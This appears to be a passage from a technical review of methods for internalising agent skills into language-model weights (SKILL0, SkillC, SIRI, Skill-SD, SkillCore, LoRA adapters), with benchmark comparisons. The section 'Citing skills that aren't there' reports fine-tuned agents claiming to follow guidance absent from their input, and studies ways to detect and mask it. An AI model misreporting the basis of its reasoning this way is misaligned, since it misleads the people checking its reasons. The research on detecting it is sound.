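At 7B, SKILL0 without skills in the prompt matched SkillRL with them on ALFWorld and trailed it by 2.7 points on search. SKILL0 led at 3B, but that comparison is less informative because Lu and colleagues ran SkillRL without adding skills during training and without its cold start, which had been very important to its performance at 7B.

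SKILL0's search average has the same problem as SkillRL's, because its whole gain over AgentOCR at 7B comes from one dataset. SKILL0 scored 66.9% on Bamboogle and AgentOCR scored 36.8%, but on the other six datasets they averaged 40.6% and 40.7%. GRPO on plain text averaged 42.7% on those six.

The WebShop results give stronger support. On 128 shopping tasks, SKILL0 succeeded 66.4% of the time with a 3B model and 74.2% with a 7B model, compared with 56.3% and 59.3% for AgentOCR. Putting the skills back into the prompt slightly lowered SKILL0's success rates, to 64.1% and 71.9%, so these models didn't depend on having the skills there.

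SKILL0's prompts are shorter than SkillRL's because it removes skill text and switches to images. On ALFWorld at 3B, SkillRL uses 2,210 tokens per step and SKILL0 uses 380. GRPO on text, which has neither skills nor images, uses 1,020. Removing skill text therefore accounts for about 1,190 of the 1,830 tokens saved, or 65%, and switching to images accounts for the other 640. AgentOCR also uses 380 tokens per step, but SKILL0 has a higher success rate.

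### What the curriculum contributes

Lu and colleagues tested changes to the curriculum with the 3B model on ALFWorld. They ran each trained model with and without skills in its prompt:

| Version | With skills (%) | Without skills (%) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SKILL0, limits of 6, 3 and 0 | 86.3 | 87.9 | +1.6 |
| Limit of 6 throughout | 85.9 | 72.6 | −13.3 |
| No skills at any stage | – | 78.9 | – |
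| Five stages: 6, 4, 2, 1 and 0 | 70.3 | 71.1 | +0.8 |
| No filter | 81.6 | 78.9 | −2.7 |
| Random selection instead of ranking | 76.6 | 62.9 | −13.7 |

The most useful baseline is a model trained the same way but without skills. SKILL0 scored 9.0 points higher than this baseline. A model given up to six skill files throughout training scored 6.3 points lower than the baseline once the skills were removed.

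The agent depended on skills mainly in a few task types. With the constant limit, removing the skills cut success on heating tasks from 95.2% to 25.8% and on cooling tasks from 74.1% to 36.7%. Success on cleaning tasks and two-object tasks rose slightly.

Some of the other results are hard to explain. If random selection used the normal limits, the model spent the last third of its training without skills, yet it still lost 13.7 points when tested without them. The five-stage schedule did worse than the version without skills, even though it removes fewer skills at a time, which the paper's mathematical analysis favours. Measuring helpfulness every 20 steps instead of every 10 lowered the score from 87.9% to 78.1%. Either the method is very sensitive to its settings or the scores vary a lot by chance. Lu and colleagues give only one score for each version, so readers can't tell which.

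### The rise and fall of helpfulness

During training, the helpfulness of each skill file first rose and then fell back towards zero. At the start, the model hadn't learned to follow skills, so they made little difference. As it learned to use them, the gap between its success rates with and without skills widened. Later, as the limit on skills in the prompt fell, the success rate without them caught up. Lu and colleagues take this as evidence that the knowledge had moved into the model's weights.

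A skill can become less helpful during training because the model has internalised it, or simply because the model has become good at the task through practice. For example, a model that has learned to heat an apple by trial and error no longer needs the file on heating. A pilot study in *SkillScaffold* found that skills helped on average when the model solved a task in only a minority of four attempts without skills, and slightly hurt performance when it solved the task in most or all of them.

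*R²Orch* (2026) measures the current benefit of a skill more carefully. It hides the skill in randomly chosen attempts at each task, compares the results with those of the other attempts, and withdraws the skill once the model does as well without it. Withdrawal then depends less on a fixed schedule, but the comparison doesn't show whether the model learned the procedure from the skill or from practice.

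### SkillC: more credit for success without the skill

SKILL0 chooses which files to remove based on how helpful they are, but its weight updates have the same credit problem as SkillRL's and can't favour attempts that would have succeeded without help. Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) call this "internalization blindness" in *SKILLC*. Their method, SkillC, gives the skill to some attempts at a task and not to others.

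Each attempt then gets the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma} + 0.4\left(\frac{R_i - \mu_z}{\sigma_z} \pm C\right).$$

The first term compares the attempt with all the others. The second compares it only with attempts under the same condition $z$ (with or without the skill). The correction $C$ is proportional to the gap between the success rates with and without the skill, and is zero if the skill doesn't help. SkillC adds $C$ for attempts without the skill and subtracts it for attempts with the skill.

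Suppose three of four attempts with the skill succeed and one of four succeeds without it. The gap is $0.75 - 0.25 = 0.5$. If the first term covers just these eight attempts and the correction is at full strength, the two kinds of success earn

- with the skill: $1 + 0.4 \times (0.58 - 0.5) \approx 1.03$
- without the skill: $1 + 0.4 \times (1.73 + 0.5) \approx 1.89$

Most of the difference comes from comparing attempts within each condition, where the only skill-free success stands out from the failures. The correction matters less because SkillC also adds it to skill-free failures, and in standard policy-gradient theory, adding the same number to every attempt from one prompt barely changes the average update. However, Lin and colleagues report flatter learning curves when they weakened the correction.

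SkillC also measures the gap on validation tasks and reduces the share of attempts with skills as the gap closes. On ALFWorld, it permanently removes a skill once the gap disappears. The gap shrank steadily during training and ended slightly below zero. In the same paper's run of SKILL0, a sizeable gap remained until the skills were removed on schedule.

With Qwen2.5-7B and no skills in the prompt, SkillC succeeded on 90.6% of ALFWorld tasks and 74.0% of WebShop tasks, 4.7 and 3.1 points more than SKILL0 (85.9% and 70.9%). The 5.5% and 4.4% in the abstract are relative gains. SKILL0's own paper reports higher scores, 89.8% and 74.2%, with a vision-language model of similar size. Compared with those scores, SkillC is 0.8 points ahead on ALFWorld and 0.2 points behind on WebShop.

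The gains were also uneven. SkillC succeeded on 88.9% of two-object tasks, compared with 55.5% for SKILL0, but on only 88.5% of simple pick-and-place tasks, compared with SKILL0's 100%. Lin and colleagues explain that where the model already does well, the gap is too small to measure reliably, so SkillC may retire the skill too early. Without paired attempts, SkillC's overall score on ALFWorld fell to 87.3%. SkillC needs about 30% more computation than GRPO.

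### SkillScaffold: skills for tasks the model fails

SKILL0 and SkillC start with a finished library and give out skills by task type. SkillScaffold writes new skills for each training task and uses one only when it seems likely to help:

1. The model makes four "scout" attempts at the task without a skill.
2. The same model reads the attempts and their outcomes and writes four candidate skills.
3. SkillScaffold estimates the usefulness of each candidate without running the agent again.
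4. If the best estimate is positive, the model makes four more attempts with that skill in its prompt. Otherwise, it makes them without one.
5. All eight attempts train the model with GRPO, and the usefulness estimates train it to write better skills.

To make the estimate, SkillScaffold puts the candidate $s$ into the prompt and recalculates how likely the model would have been to write each scout attempt. Let $d(s, \tau)$ be the resulting change in the average log-probability per token of attempt $\tau$. When some scouts succeeded and others failed, the utility is

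$$U(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{mean of } d \text{ over successes} - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{mean of } d \text{ over failures}.$$

If a skill raises the average for successes by 0.06 and lowers the average for failures by 0.02, its utility is $0.5 \times 0.06 + 0.5 \times 0.02 = 0.04$. Only the average for successes counts when all the scouts succeeded, and when all failed, the utility is the average for failures with its sign reversed.

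This formula has a built-in bias. The model wrote the scout attempts without a skill, so adding any skill to the prompt tends to make their text less likely. The utility therefore tends to be positive when all the scouts failed and negative when all succeeded, almost regardless of what the skill contains. SkillScaffold did inject skills for nearly all tasks where every scout failed and for few where every scout succeeded.

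The bias may be useful, since skills help most on tasks that the model can't yet solve. In the pilot study, the success rate was 61.8% without skills, 60.1% with a random candidate skill, 63.0% with the best candidate every time and 67.6% with the best candidate only when its utility was positive. Using the best candidate instead of a random one added 2.9 percentage points, and leaving it out when its utility wasn't positive added another 4.6.

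On ALFWorld, attempts made after the scouts had a success rate 21.1 points higher than the scouts' own on tasks that all four scouts had failed. The rate was 5.4 points higher on tasks with mixed results and 2.3 points lower on tasks that all four had solved. The first gain is partly a selection effect. A model that can solve a task 20% of the time fails four times in a row with probability $0.8^4 \approx 41\%$, and its next attempts still succeed 20% of the time without any skill. A fair test would compare new attempts with and without the skill on the same failed tasks.

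With Qwen3-8B and no skills at inference, SkillScaffold did better than GRPO on all four benchmarks:

| Success rate (%) | GRPO | SkillScaffold |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 85.6 | 94.8 |
| WebShop | 36.5 | 45.1 |
| ScienceWorld (simulated science lab) | 72.9 | 77.1 |
| τ²-Bench | 60.0 | 63.4 |

On WebShop, SkillScaffold scored 46.6% in product categories it had trained on and 42.0% in new ones. SkillRL, which still had skills in its prompt, scored 91.2% on ALFWorld and 38.6% on WebShop.

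### Whether practice alone would have been enough

*SkillScaffold* also tested internalisation directly, by taking training tasks on which a skill had helped early on and testing a later version of the model on them without skills. Success rose by 29.6 points on ALFWorld (54 tasks), 65.0 on ScienceWorld (50 tasks) and 16.6 on τ²-Bench (98 tasks). It also rose by 19.7 points on WebShop, but the lower end of the 95% interval was zero. In one example, the early model repeatedly put a bar of soap on a counter without washing it first. A skill supplied the missing step, and a later version of the model washed the soap without the skill in its prompt.

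These gains show that the model learned to do the tasks unaided, but they don't show that the skills caused the improvement. The model had much more practice between the two tests, and models trained with ordinary GRPO also improve with practice. To isolate the effect of the skills, the researchers would have had to train two copies of the early model on the same tasks, one with skills and one without, and compare them on these tasks.

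One of SkillScaffold's ablations comes close, although it measures success on the test tasks instead. The model still learned to write skills, but the software never put them into its prompt. It scored 90.3% on ALFWorld, compared with 94.8% for the full method and 85.6% for GRPO. On WebShop, the three scores were 41.5%, 45.1% and 36.5%. So slightly more than half of SkillScaffold's lead over GRPO on each benchmark came without the model using skills during its attempts. Putting skills in the prompt added 4.5 points on ALFWorld, or about six of its 134 test tasks.

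The evidence for SKILL0 varies between papers. Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Grounded Skill Internalization for Vision-Language Agents*, trained Qwen3.5-4B with SKILL0 and with plain GRPO. GRPO won by 11 points and took 5.65 hours, compared with 19.14 for SKILL0. In 2.9% of its test runs, the SKILL0 model also referred to guidance that wasn't in its prompt. Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Skill0.5*, trained models on three of ALFWorld's six task types and tested them on all six. The table shows success rates on ALFWorld without skills, using only the trained task types for Zhu and colleagues:

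| Results from | SKILL0 (%) | GRPO (%) | Another method that never uses skills (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues, 7B | 89.8 | 81.8 | AgentOCR: 81.2 |
| Lin and colleagues | 85.9 | 77.6 | GiGPO: 90.8 |
| Zhu and colleagues | 85.1 | 80.5 | RLOO: 85.1 |
| Liu and colleagues | 81.0 | 92.0 | – |

SKILL0 beat GRPO in three of the four comparisons, but GiGPO and RLOO, two other algorithms that learn from groups of attempts, did at least as well as SKILL0 in two of them. GiGPO also matched SkillC on ALFWorld and came within 1.2 points of it on WebShop. As with SkillRL, a better training algorithm improved results about as much as the skills did. Combining the two might improve results further, but none of these comparisons tested that.

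Internalised skills may also be less useful for unfamiliar tasks. On the three task types missing from training, Zhu and colleagues measured success rates of 39.6% for SKILL0 and 43.4% for GRPO. The gap is only two tasks out of 53, but there is no sign that SKILL0's skills carried over. Zhu and colleagues argue that habits learned from one type of task can conflict with the procedure for another.

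Their own method, Skill0.5, trains the model to internalise only general advice, such as searching each place once, and leaves task-specific skills in the prompt. It gives the model more credit on easy tasks where those skills make a difference, the opposite of SkillC's rule. It scored 93.1% on the trained task types and 58.5% on the new ones. But unlike SKILL0 and GRPO, it had skills written for the new types in its prompt, so the second score doesn't measure internalisation alone.

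## Copying skill-guided behaviour into a model that sees no skill

SKILL0 and SkillC remove skills from the prompt and rely on rewards to maintain performance. Context distillation instead trains the model directly to act as it would with the skill. A teacher receives the task and the skill, a student receives only the task, and training moves the student's choices towards the teacher's. The teacher and student are often the same model with different prompts.

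### The loss

The term comes from *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). Its researchers wanted a model to behave as if its prompt contained fourteen sample conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. Fine-tuning on those conversations would teach something different, as they illustrated with a list of the numbers 1 to 63. A model with the list in its prompt expects 64 next, but a model fine-tuned on the list doesn't expect 64 at the start of a new text. Their loss instead compares the original model $p_0$, which has the context $C$ in its prompt, with the model in training $p_\theta$, which doesn't:

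$$L(\theta) = D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_0(X \mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\big)$$

The KL divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and $X$ is text from a large general collection. For an agent, the context is a skill $s$, and the model chooses an action $a$ given the task and history $x$. The loss at one step is then

$$\sum_a \pi_T(a \mid x, s)\,\ln\frac{\pi_T(a \mid x, s)}{\pi_\theta(a \mid x)},$$

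where $\pi_T$ is the teacher and $\pi_\theta$ the student.

Suppose an agent has opened September's sales report and can either set the time zone or export straight away. The teacher, with the skill, gives these actions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, while the student gives them 0.3 and 0.7. The loss is $0.9\ln(0.9/0.3) + 0.1\ln(0.1/0.7) \approx 0.79$. If training moves the student to 0.8 and 0.2, the loss falls to 0.04, and it reaches zero when the two models give the same probabilities.

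Unlike a single reward at the end of an attempt, this loss gives the student a target at every step. But it doesn't check whether the teacher is right. If the skill made the teacher set every shop's dashboard to New York time, the student would learn to do the same.

Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022), in *Learning by Distilling Context*, applied the method to written task instructions. The teacher model received a task description and four examples, while the student received only the input. On ten language tasks, the student's average score for overlap with the reference answers rose from 9.0 to 34.7, compared with 43.4 for the teacher. The student used about one-eleventh as many tokens as the teacher.

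A student also has to learn when a procedure applies. Snell and colleagues trained a model to perform a different task for each number in its prompt. When each number always came with the same kind of text, the model mostly relied on the text instead of the number. Given the wrong number, it still scored 61% on the task that usually went with that text. Mixing the kinds of text during training lowered this to 16%. Similarly, an agent that practises on only one dashboard might learn to change the time zone on every dashboard.

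### Whose attempts to train on

The simplest procedure is to have the teacher attempt the tasks and train the student on the results. *Instruct, Not Answer* (2026) points out that the student may later get into situations the teacher rarely encountered. For example, a teacher that always sets the time zone first never has to repair a report that is missing an evening's data. In on-policy distillation, the student instead makes the attempts, without the skill, and the teacher, with the skill in its prompt, calculates how likely each of the student's actions should have been.

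Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, compared the two. The context was a set of lessons that a model had written after earlier attempts. The table shows accuracy on mathematics problems and two puzzle games, with a different Qwen3 model for each:

| Accuracy (%) | Mathematics | Frozen Lake | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lessons | 75.0 | 6.3 | 9.4 |
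| Lessons in the prompt | 79.0 | 31.4 | 48.4 |
| Distilled from the teacher's attempts | 79.5 | 35.2 | 51.6 |
| Distilled from the student's attempts | 80.9 | 38.3 | 53.9 |

Both kinds of distillation did slightly better than leaving the lessons in the prompt. Using the student's attempts gave a small but consistent advantage of three or four of the 128 test games on each puzzle. Some or all of that advantage may come from another change in the on-policy version, which reversed the divergence to $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_T)$. The original form mainly penalises a student for neglecting actions that the teacher often takes, while the reversed form mainly penalises it for taking actions that the teacher rarely takes. In the time-zone example, the reversed divergence is about 1.03.

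The content of the teacher's extra information matters too. According to *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of on-policy self-distillation, such information is safe if the student could work it out from what it observes, and harmful if the student has to presuppose or memorise it. A rule to compare the last order with the shop's closing time should be safe, but the fact that September had 1,284 orders would not be. The review describes an experiment in which training with the teacher's extra information lowered reasoning models' scores by up to 17% in relative terms.

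### SIRI: skills as temporary guidance

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SIRI*, have the agent write its own skills, learn from the attempts that they improved and then discard them:

1. The model first trains without skills for 30 to 50 steps. It uses GiGPO, the algorithm that assigns credit to individual steps, so that it has some good attempts to learn from.
2. It then summarises its successful skill-free attempts as skills. Each has a condition, a strategy and a few key steps. One ALFWorld skill applies when an object isn't in the first place searched, and advises going to the next most likely place.
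3. The model attempts each training task eight times, four with relevant skills in its prompt and four without. The difference between the two average returns, $\Delta$, updates a running score for every skill retrieved. SIRI promotes skills with positive scores and retires those whose scores stay negative.
4. Once at least five skills are active and retrieved skills have begun to help often enough, the model starts learning to take skill-guided actions without the skills in its prompt.
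5. After training, SIRI throws the library away.

In step 4, SIRI uses skill-guided attempts only from tasks where $\Delta$ is positive. It gives each action $a$ in those attempts the weight

$$w = \frac{\max(A, 0)}{\bar A_+},$$

where $A$ is the action's advantage and $\bar A_+$ is the average of the positive advantages. It then minimises $-w \ln \pi_\theta(a \mid x)$, with no skill in $x$. Suppose three of four attempts succeed with the skill and one of four without it, so $\Delta = 0.5$. If setting the time zone has an advantage of 1.2, a needless click on "Customers" has $-0.4$ and the average positive advantage is 0.8, their weights are 1.5 and 0. The model learns to set the time zone and ignores the click. SIRI copies only actions, leaving out the reasoning before them, and training on rewards continues alongside.

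The test is noisy because it uses only four attempts on each side. On a task that the model solves half the time, a useless skill would produce a positive $\Delta$ about 36% of the time. This does limited damage, though, because SIRI still copies only actions with positive advantages.

He and colleagues tested what each stage contributed on WebShop, using Qwen2.5-7B:

| Version | Success rate (%) |
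|---|---|
| GiGPO without skills | 72.8 |
| SIRI without the warm-up in step 1 | 71.1 |
| Before internalisation, skills in the prompt | 80.5 |
| Before internalisation, no skills in the prompt | 71.9 |
| Full SIRI, no skills in the prompt | 81.3 |

Before internalisation, removing the skills lowered the model's score by 8.6 points. Afterwards, the model did about as well without skills as it had with them. The 0.8-point difference is probably one task, since the validation set has 128 tasks. SIRI also scored 7.3 points higher than SkillC on the same benchmark with the same base model.

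The ALFWorld gain was much smaller, from 90.8% with GiGPO to 93.0%, or about three tasks. A model with 1.5 billion weights showed the same pattern, gaining 0.8 points on ALFWorld and 7.7 on WebShop. When Gemini 3 Flash wrote the skills, the agent learned faster at first but had lost most of its lead by the end of training. He and colleagues used a single random seed, so the variation between runs is unknown.

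SIRI's ablations also leave open whether the model would have improved just as much by copying its own successful attempts made without skills. In *Context-Grounded Skill Internalization for Vision-Language Agents*, Liu and colleagues ran a similar comparison using plain fine-tuning. They trained one copy of Qwen3.5-4B on 773 successful ALFWorld attempts made without a skill, and another on 773 made with one, after removing the skill from the training prompts. When tested without skills, the first model completed 54.7% of tasks and the second completed 82.5%.

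This is better evidence that skills help than most of the reinforcement-learning comparisons, because both models learned from the same number of successes. The benefit remained after the skill was removed, though some of it may come from the choice of tasks, since an agent with a skill can solve harder tasks and so provide examples of them.

### Skill-SD: the teacher scores the student's actions

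In SIRI, the student learns from attempts made with the skill. *Skill-SD* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) never puts skills in the student's prompt. The student attempts each task, and another language model summarises its completed attempts into skills that record what worked, what failed and which workflow to follow. On later attempts at the same task, the teacher receives the best of these skills, with some preference for ones it has rarely used, and scores the student's actions. The teacher is a copy of the student, updated at every iteration.

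For each token, Skill-SD calculates $\ell = \ln \pi_\theta - \ln \pi_T$, which is positive when the student found the token more likely than the teacher did. The distillation loss is

$$\rho\,(e^{-\ell} - 1 + \ell),$$

where $\rho$ corrects for changes in the student since it made the attempt. In the time-zone example, treating each action as one token, $\ell$ is $\ln(0.7/0.1) \approx 1.95$ for exporting straight away and $\ln(0.3/0.9) \approx -1.10$ for setting the time zone. Training makes the export less likely and the time-zone change more likely.

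GRPO provides the main training signal, and Skill-SD adds this loss with a weight of only 0.001. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on AppWorld and on Sokoban, where one wrong push can make a puzzle unsolvable. No model had skills in its prompt in the final test:

| Success rate (%) | AppWorld | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 8.8 | 12.5 |
| Distillation without task rewards | 22.8 | 21.9 |
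| GRPO | 50.9 | 51.6 |
| GRPO with skills in the prompt during training | 42.1 | 20.3 |
| Skill-SD with a teacher that never updates | 49.1 | 50.0 |
| Skill-SD | 64.9 | 62.5 |

GRPO with skills in the prompt had the highest success rate on AppWorld's training tasks but did worse than plain GRPO once the skills were removed. This matches SKILL0's results when skills stayed in the prompt throughout training. With a frozen teacher, Skill-SD had no advantage over GRPO, so its gain depended on updating the teacher along with the student. When the teacher made the attempts instead of the student, training began well and then collapsed on both benchmarks.

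Skill-SD solved eight more tasks than GRPO on AppWorld and seven more puzzles on Sokoban. However, when Liu and colleagues ran both methods on ALFWorld with Qwen3.5-4B, Skill-SD scored 88.3% after 9.26 hours and GRPO scored 92.0% after 5.65 hours. They gave the teacher fixed skills instead of new ones from the student's attempts, which may have put Skill-SD at a disadvantage. Distillation without rewards fell to 0% in their test, so the results of both papers support keeping the reward.

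### SkillCore: which skills to internalise

SIRI and Skill-SD need an environment in which the agent can attempt the same task many times. A company may have only records of past sessions, which it can't easily replay. *SkillCore* (Liu, Ai and colleagues, November 2026) built a training set from such records. The agent successfully loaded a skill and then took at least one more action in only 108,514 of 3,352,057 real trajectories (3.2%). The paper concludes that models should know generally useful procedures without having to load them.

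Trajectories with skills also had a higher success rate, but this is only a correlation. Experienced users may load more skills and write clearer requests, and skills may be more common for tasks with a well-established procedure. The 3.2% figure doesn't show how many of the other sessions had a suitable skill available.

SkillCore internalises only skills that would be useful in many settings. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed 44,960 of the trajectories and rated each skill from 1 (specific to one task) to 5 (broadly reusable). A procedure for systematic debugging should rate highly, while instructions for a company's private software should not. SkillCore selects skills rated 4 or 5 if the agent applied them and the session went well.

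It then removes the scaffolding around each selected skill, including the call that loaded the skill, the text returned, any remarks about using the skill and later visits to its files. The user's request and the agent's subsequent actions stay in place. Where the scaffolding is mixed with other text, Claude rewrites the passage. A program checks that the remaining tool calls match their results, and Claude reviews whether the edited session is complete and coherent. This left 10,037 trajectories before a final limit on length.

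Training only on edited trajectories could teach a model never to load a skill. The default version of SkillCore therefore adds one unedited trajectory for every four edited ones. To test internalisation, the researchers cut off 348 recorded sessions just before the agent loaded a general skill. The model continued for up to three rounds without the skill, and Claude rated the result from 1 to 5. Another 228 tests stopped just before the agent loaded a task-specific skill, to see whether the model would still load one:

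| Model and training data | Change in quality rating | Tried to load a skill when it was withheld (%) | Tried to load a skill when it needed one (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | – | 16.7 | 50.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, edited only | +1.23 | 2.6 | 13.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, mixed | +1.00 | 19.5 | 52.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, untrained | – | 33.6 | 65.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, edited only | +0.45 | 0.9 | 7.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, mixed | +0.22 | 30.2 | 65.8 |

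The paper's abstract reports quality gains of 54.4% and 24.8% and a preserved ability to load task-specific skills, but no single version achieved both. The models with those gains were trained only on edited trajectories, and the larger model also needed twice as much data to reach its figure. The mixed versions, which still loaded skills when needed, gained 42.8% and 7.3%.

Removing the scaffolding made a difference. Training on the same sessions with it left in raised the 8B model's score by only 0.42 points and lowered the 72B model's by 0.37. These results may partly reflect the test, since the models tried to load the withheld skill in 44.5% and 59.5% of cases, respectively, and had only three rounds to make progress.

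The results also give reason to doubt that the gain comes mainly from internalising particular skills. The 8B model trained on edited data did better than the untrained model in 82.8% of all comparisons, and in 82.2% of those involving skills absent from its training data. It can't have copied those skills from the training sessions, so it must have learned something more general, perhaps to keep working when no skill is available. Moreover, Claude selected, edited and judged the data, and none of these tests ran a task to completion.

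*Bidirectional Context Self-Distillation for Reinforcement Learning of Skill-Based LLM Agents* (2026) instead keeps skills in the prompt and trains the model to use them better, on the grounds that internalised skills are harder to inspect, edit and transfer. SkillCore's mixture is a compromise, since it keeps procedures that depend on one company's systems in files that people can correct.

### Citing skills that aren't there

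Removing a skill from the training prompt doesn't remove mentions of it from the agent's reasoning. In *Context-Grounded Skill Internalization for Vision-Language Agents* (November 2026), Liu and colleagues had Qwen3.5 models solve tasks with a skill, deleted the skill from the prompts and fine-tuned the same models on their successful attempts, including the reasoning. The fine-tuned models referred to guidance that wasn't in the input in between 12.2% and 46.0% of test attempts.

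While solving a puzzle from ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark in which agents infer how a grid of coloured squares changes, one model wrote that it would create a file "as described in the guidance", although it had received no guidance. It solved the puzzle, so a reward for solving the task wouldn't reveal the problem, but a person checking the agent's reasons would look for instructions that didn't exist.

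How often references to the missing skill appear depends on what is counted. The main figures include mentions of named strategies from the skill, such as the "Destination First Policy". If only explicit claims about guidance or instructions count, the highest rate on WebShop falls from 46.0% to 16.8%, while the highest rate on ARC-AGI-1 falls only from 37.3% to 34.8%.

Several simple remedies failed:

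- Telling the teacher not to mention the skill increased such references in its attempts from 38.9% to 51.9%. Some of the new ones cited the instruction not to mention it.
- Searching for words such as "guide" and "strategy" missed many references and flagged many harmless sentences.
- Reducing the weight of suspect sentences in training, without removing them entirely, left references in 28.4% of WebShop attempts for the 4B model.
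- Running GRPO afterwards raised success rates but left 69% to 86% of the problem in place.

The researchers address this with a detector that compares how likely the model finds each sentence with and without the skill. This comparison isn't enough by itself, because the skill also makes sensible plans easier to predict. Only sentences that credit the skill are a problem, but a plan to look inside a container may become less likely without the skill even if the sentence doesn't credit it. The detector therefore also uses the model's internal representation of the sentence. During fine-tuning, the flagged sentences stay in the context, but the model isn't trained to produce them.

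The table gives the success rate and then, after the slash, the share of attempts with an unsupported reference. All the models ran without a skill:

| Benchmark and model (%) | Skill kept in training prompt | Skill removed | Skill removed, sentences masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, 4B | 76.3 / 1.8 | 83.9 / 16.1 | 85.0 / 4.4 |
| WebShop, 4B | 35.4 / 1.4 | 39.2 / 46.0 | 41.6 / 3.4 |
| ARC-AGI-1, 4B | 5.3 / 0.0 | 13.3 / 15.8 | 16.8 / 1.3 |
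| ALFWorld, 9B | 74.8 / 2.2 | 82.8 / 33.9 | 85.8 / 1.8 |
| WebShop, 9B | 43.0 / 0.2 | 46.8 / 12.2 | 47.0 / 1.0 |
| ARC-AGI-1, 9B | 20.0 / 0.0 | 27.5 / 37.3 | 29.5 / 10.3 |

Masking removed 72.5% to 94.6% of the references to missing guidance without a significant change in success. For the 4B models, it affected at most 1.21% of the training tokens. Masking a similar number of random sentences on WebShop left the rate of these references at 49.4%, so the reduction depended on which sentences were masked. Detection was least reliable on ARC-AGI-1, where about one in ten attempts by the 9B model still cited missing guidance.

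SIRI should be less prone to this fault because it copies actions without the reasoning around them. Liu and colleagues found no such references in their run of Skill-SD, where the student writes its own reasoning.

Fine-tuning on skill-guided attempts before reinforcement learning also improved the final result. On ALFWorld, the 4B model reached 96.4% after fine-tuning with masked sentences and then GRPO, 4.4 points (12 of 274 tasks) more than with GRPO alone. The two stages took 5.93 hours, slightly longer than GRPO alone, though this excludes the time to collect and process the skill-guided attempts.

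## Storing skills as add-on weights and learning them one after another

A skill trained into a model's own weights is hard to remove or replace with a newer version. An adapter avoids this problem by storing the skill in a small set of extra weights, separate from the model's own. The software loads the adapter when a task needs the skill and unloads it afterwards, and the prompt contains no skill text.

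### The low-rank update

The most common kind of adapter is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). A language model contains many large matrices of weights, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. LoRA leaves a matrix $W$ unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + BA$$

Suppose $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million weights. At rank 8, $A$ reduces the 4,096 incoming numbers to 8, and $B$ expands those 8 into 4,096 corrections to the output of $W$. Training changes only the weights in $A$ and $B$, which total $2 \times 8 \times 4{,}096 = 65{,}536$, or 0.4% as many as in $W$.

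A complete adapter has such a pair for many of the model's matrices. In one of the methods below, an adapter for a model with 27 billion weights has about 6 million weights and takes up 24 MB.

### Four ways to make the adapter

*Skill-to-LoRA* (Zhang and Qi, 2026) trains a separate adapter for each skill by context distillation. A language model reads the SKILL.md file, writes example requests (64 in the chosen set-up) and answers them with the skill in its prompt. The adapter learns to produce the same answers without the skill text. The answers are short written walkthroughs, not recordings of an agent at work.

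*Parametric Skills* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) avoids a separate training run for each skill by using a hypernetwork, a neural network that outputs the weights of another network. The hypernetwork takes a skill's text and produces an adapter in a single pass. It needs to be trained once for each backbone model. It first trains on about 101,000 skill documents, learning to make adapters that let the model reproduce them. It then learns to make adapters that help the model solve tasks, including long coding sessions. Learning to reproduce the text isn't enough, because without the first round of task training, the score on SkillEval, a benchmark of 100 agent tasks, fell from 63.1 to 50.1. The same model scored 60.2 with no skill.

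*LatentSkill* (2026) describes a similar hypernetwork, trained on about 171,000 skill documents but only 737 task trajectories, which cover eight skills.

*PEAM* (Guo, Gong and colleagues, 2026) trains adapters on an agent's experience in Minecraft. Each adapter learns to imitate successful programs and to prefer a corrected program to the failed version it replaced. With preference training alone, the adapter produced code in the required format in none of 12 test cases, compared with all 12 when it also learned to imitate successes. If the adapter's program fails during a task, GPT-4o takes over.

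| Method | What goes in | What is trained once | What each skill gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill-to-LoRA | Skill text | Nothing | Its own adapter, from a training run |
| ParametricSkills | Skill text | A hypernetwork for each backbone | Its own adapter, from a single pass |
| LatentSkill | Skill text | A hypernetwork for each backbone | Its own adapter, from a single pass |
| PEAM | Successes and corrected failures | Nothing | A share of one adapter for crafting, gathering or combat |

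### Adapters compared with text in the prompt

The last column of the next table shows results for one ordinary adapter trained on demonstrations for all the tasks together. For PEAM, the text column shows results for Voyager's library of programs. SkillEval and search results are scores out of 100, and the rest are success rates.

| Method and test | No skills | Text in prompt | Skill adapters | One shared adapter |
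|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill-to-LoRA, software tasks | 28.1 | 25.7 | 31.0 | – |
| ParametricSkills, ALFWorld, Qwen3-8B | 56.6 | 75.9 | 93.4 | 91.2 |
| ParametricSkills, ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-4B | 26.6 | 24.5 | 90.2 | 82.1 |
| ParametricSkills, SkillEval, Qwen3-8B | 43.6 | 42.5 | 48.9 | 53.0 |
| ParametricSkills, SkillEval, Qwen3.5-4B | 58.6 | 57.8 | 57.8 | 61.4 |
| ParametricSkills, SkillEval, Qwen3.5-9B | 60.2 | 61.0 | 63.1 | 62.0 |
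| LatentSkill, ALFWorld, familiar rooms | 43.6 | 52.9 | 74.3 | 45.0 |
| LatentSkill, ALFWorld, unfamiliar rooms | 47.0 | 56.0 | 69.4 | 47.8 |
| LatentSkill, search questions | 28.1 | 32.6 | 35.6 | 33.8 |
| PEAM, Minecraft | 6.1 | 54.5 | 69.7 | 48.5 |

The adapters usually beat text, but they had also been trained, while the model given text in its prompt had not received that training. ParametricSkills' training data includes household tasks like those in ALFWorld. The shared adapter was also trained, and it came within 1 to 8 points of ParametricSkills on ALFWorld and beat it on SkillEval with two of the three models.

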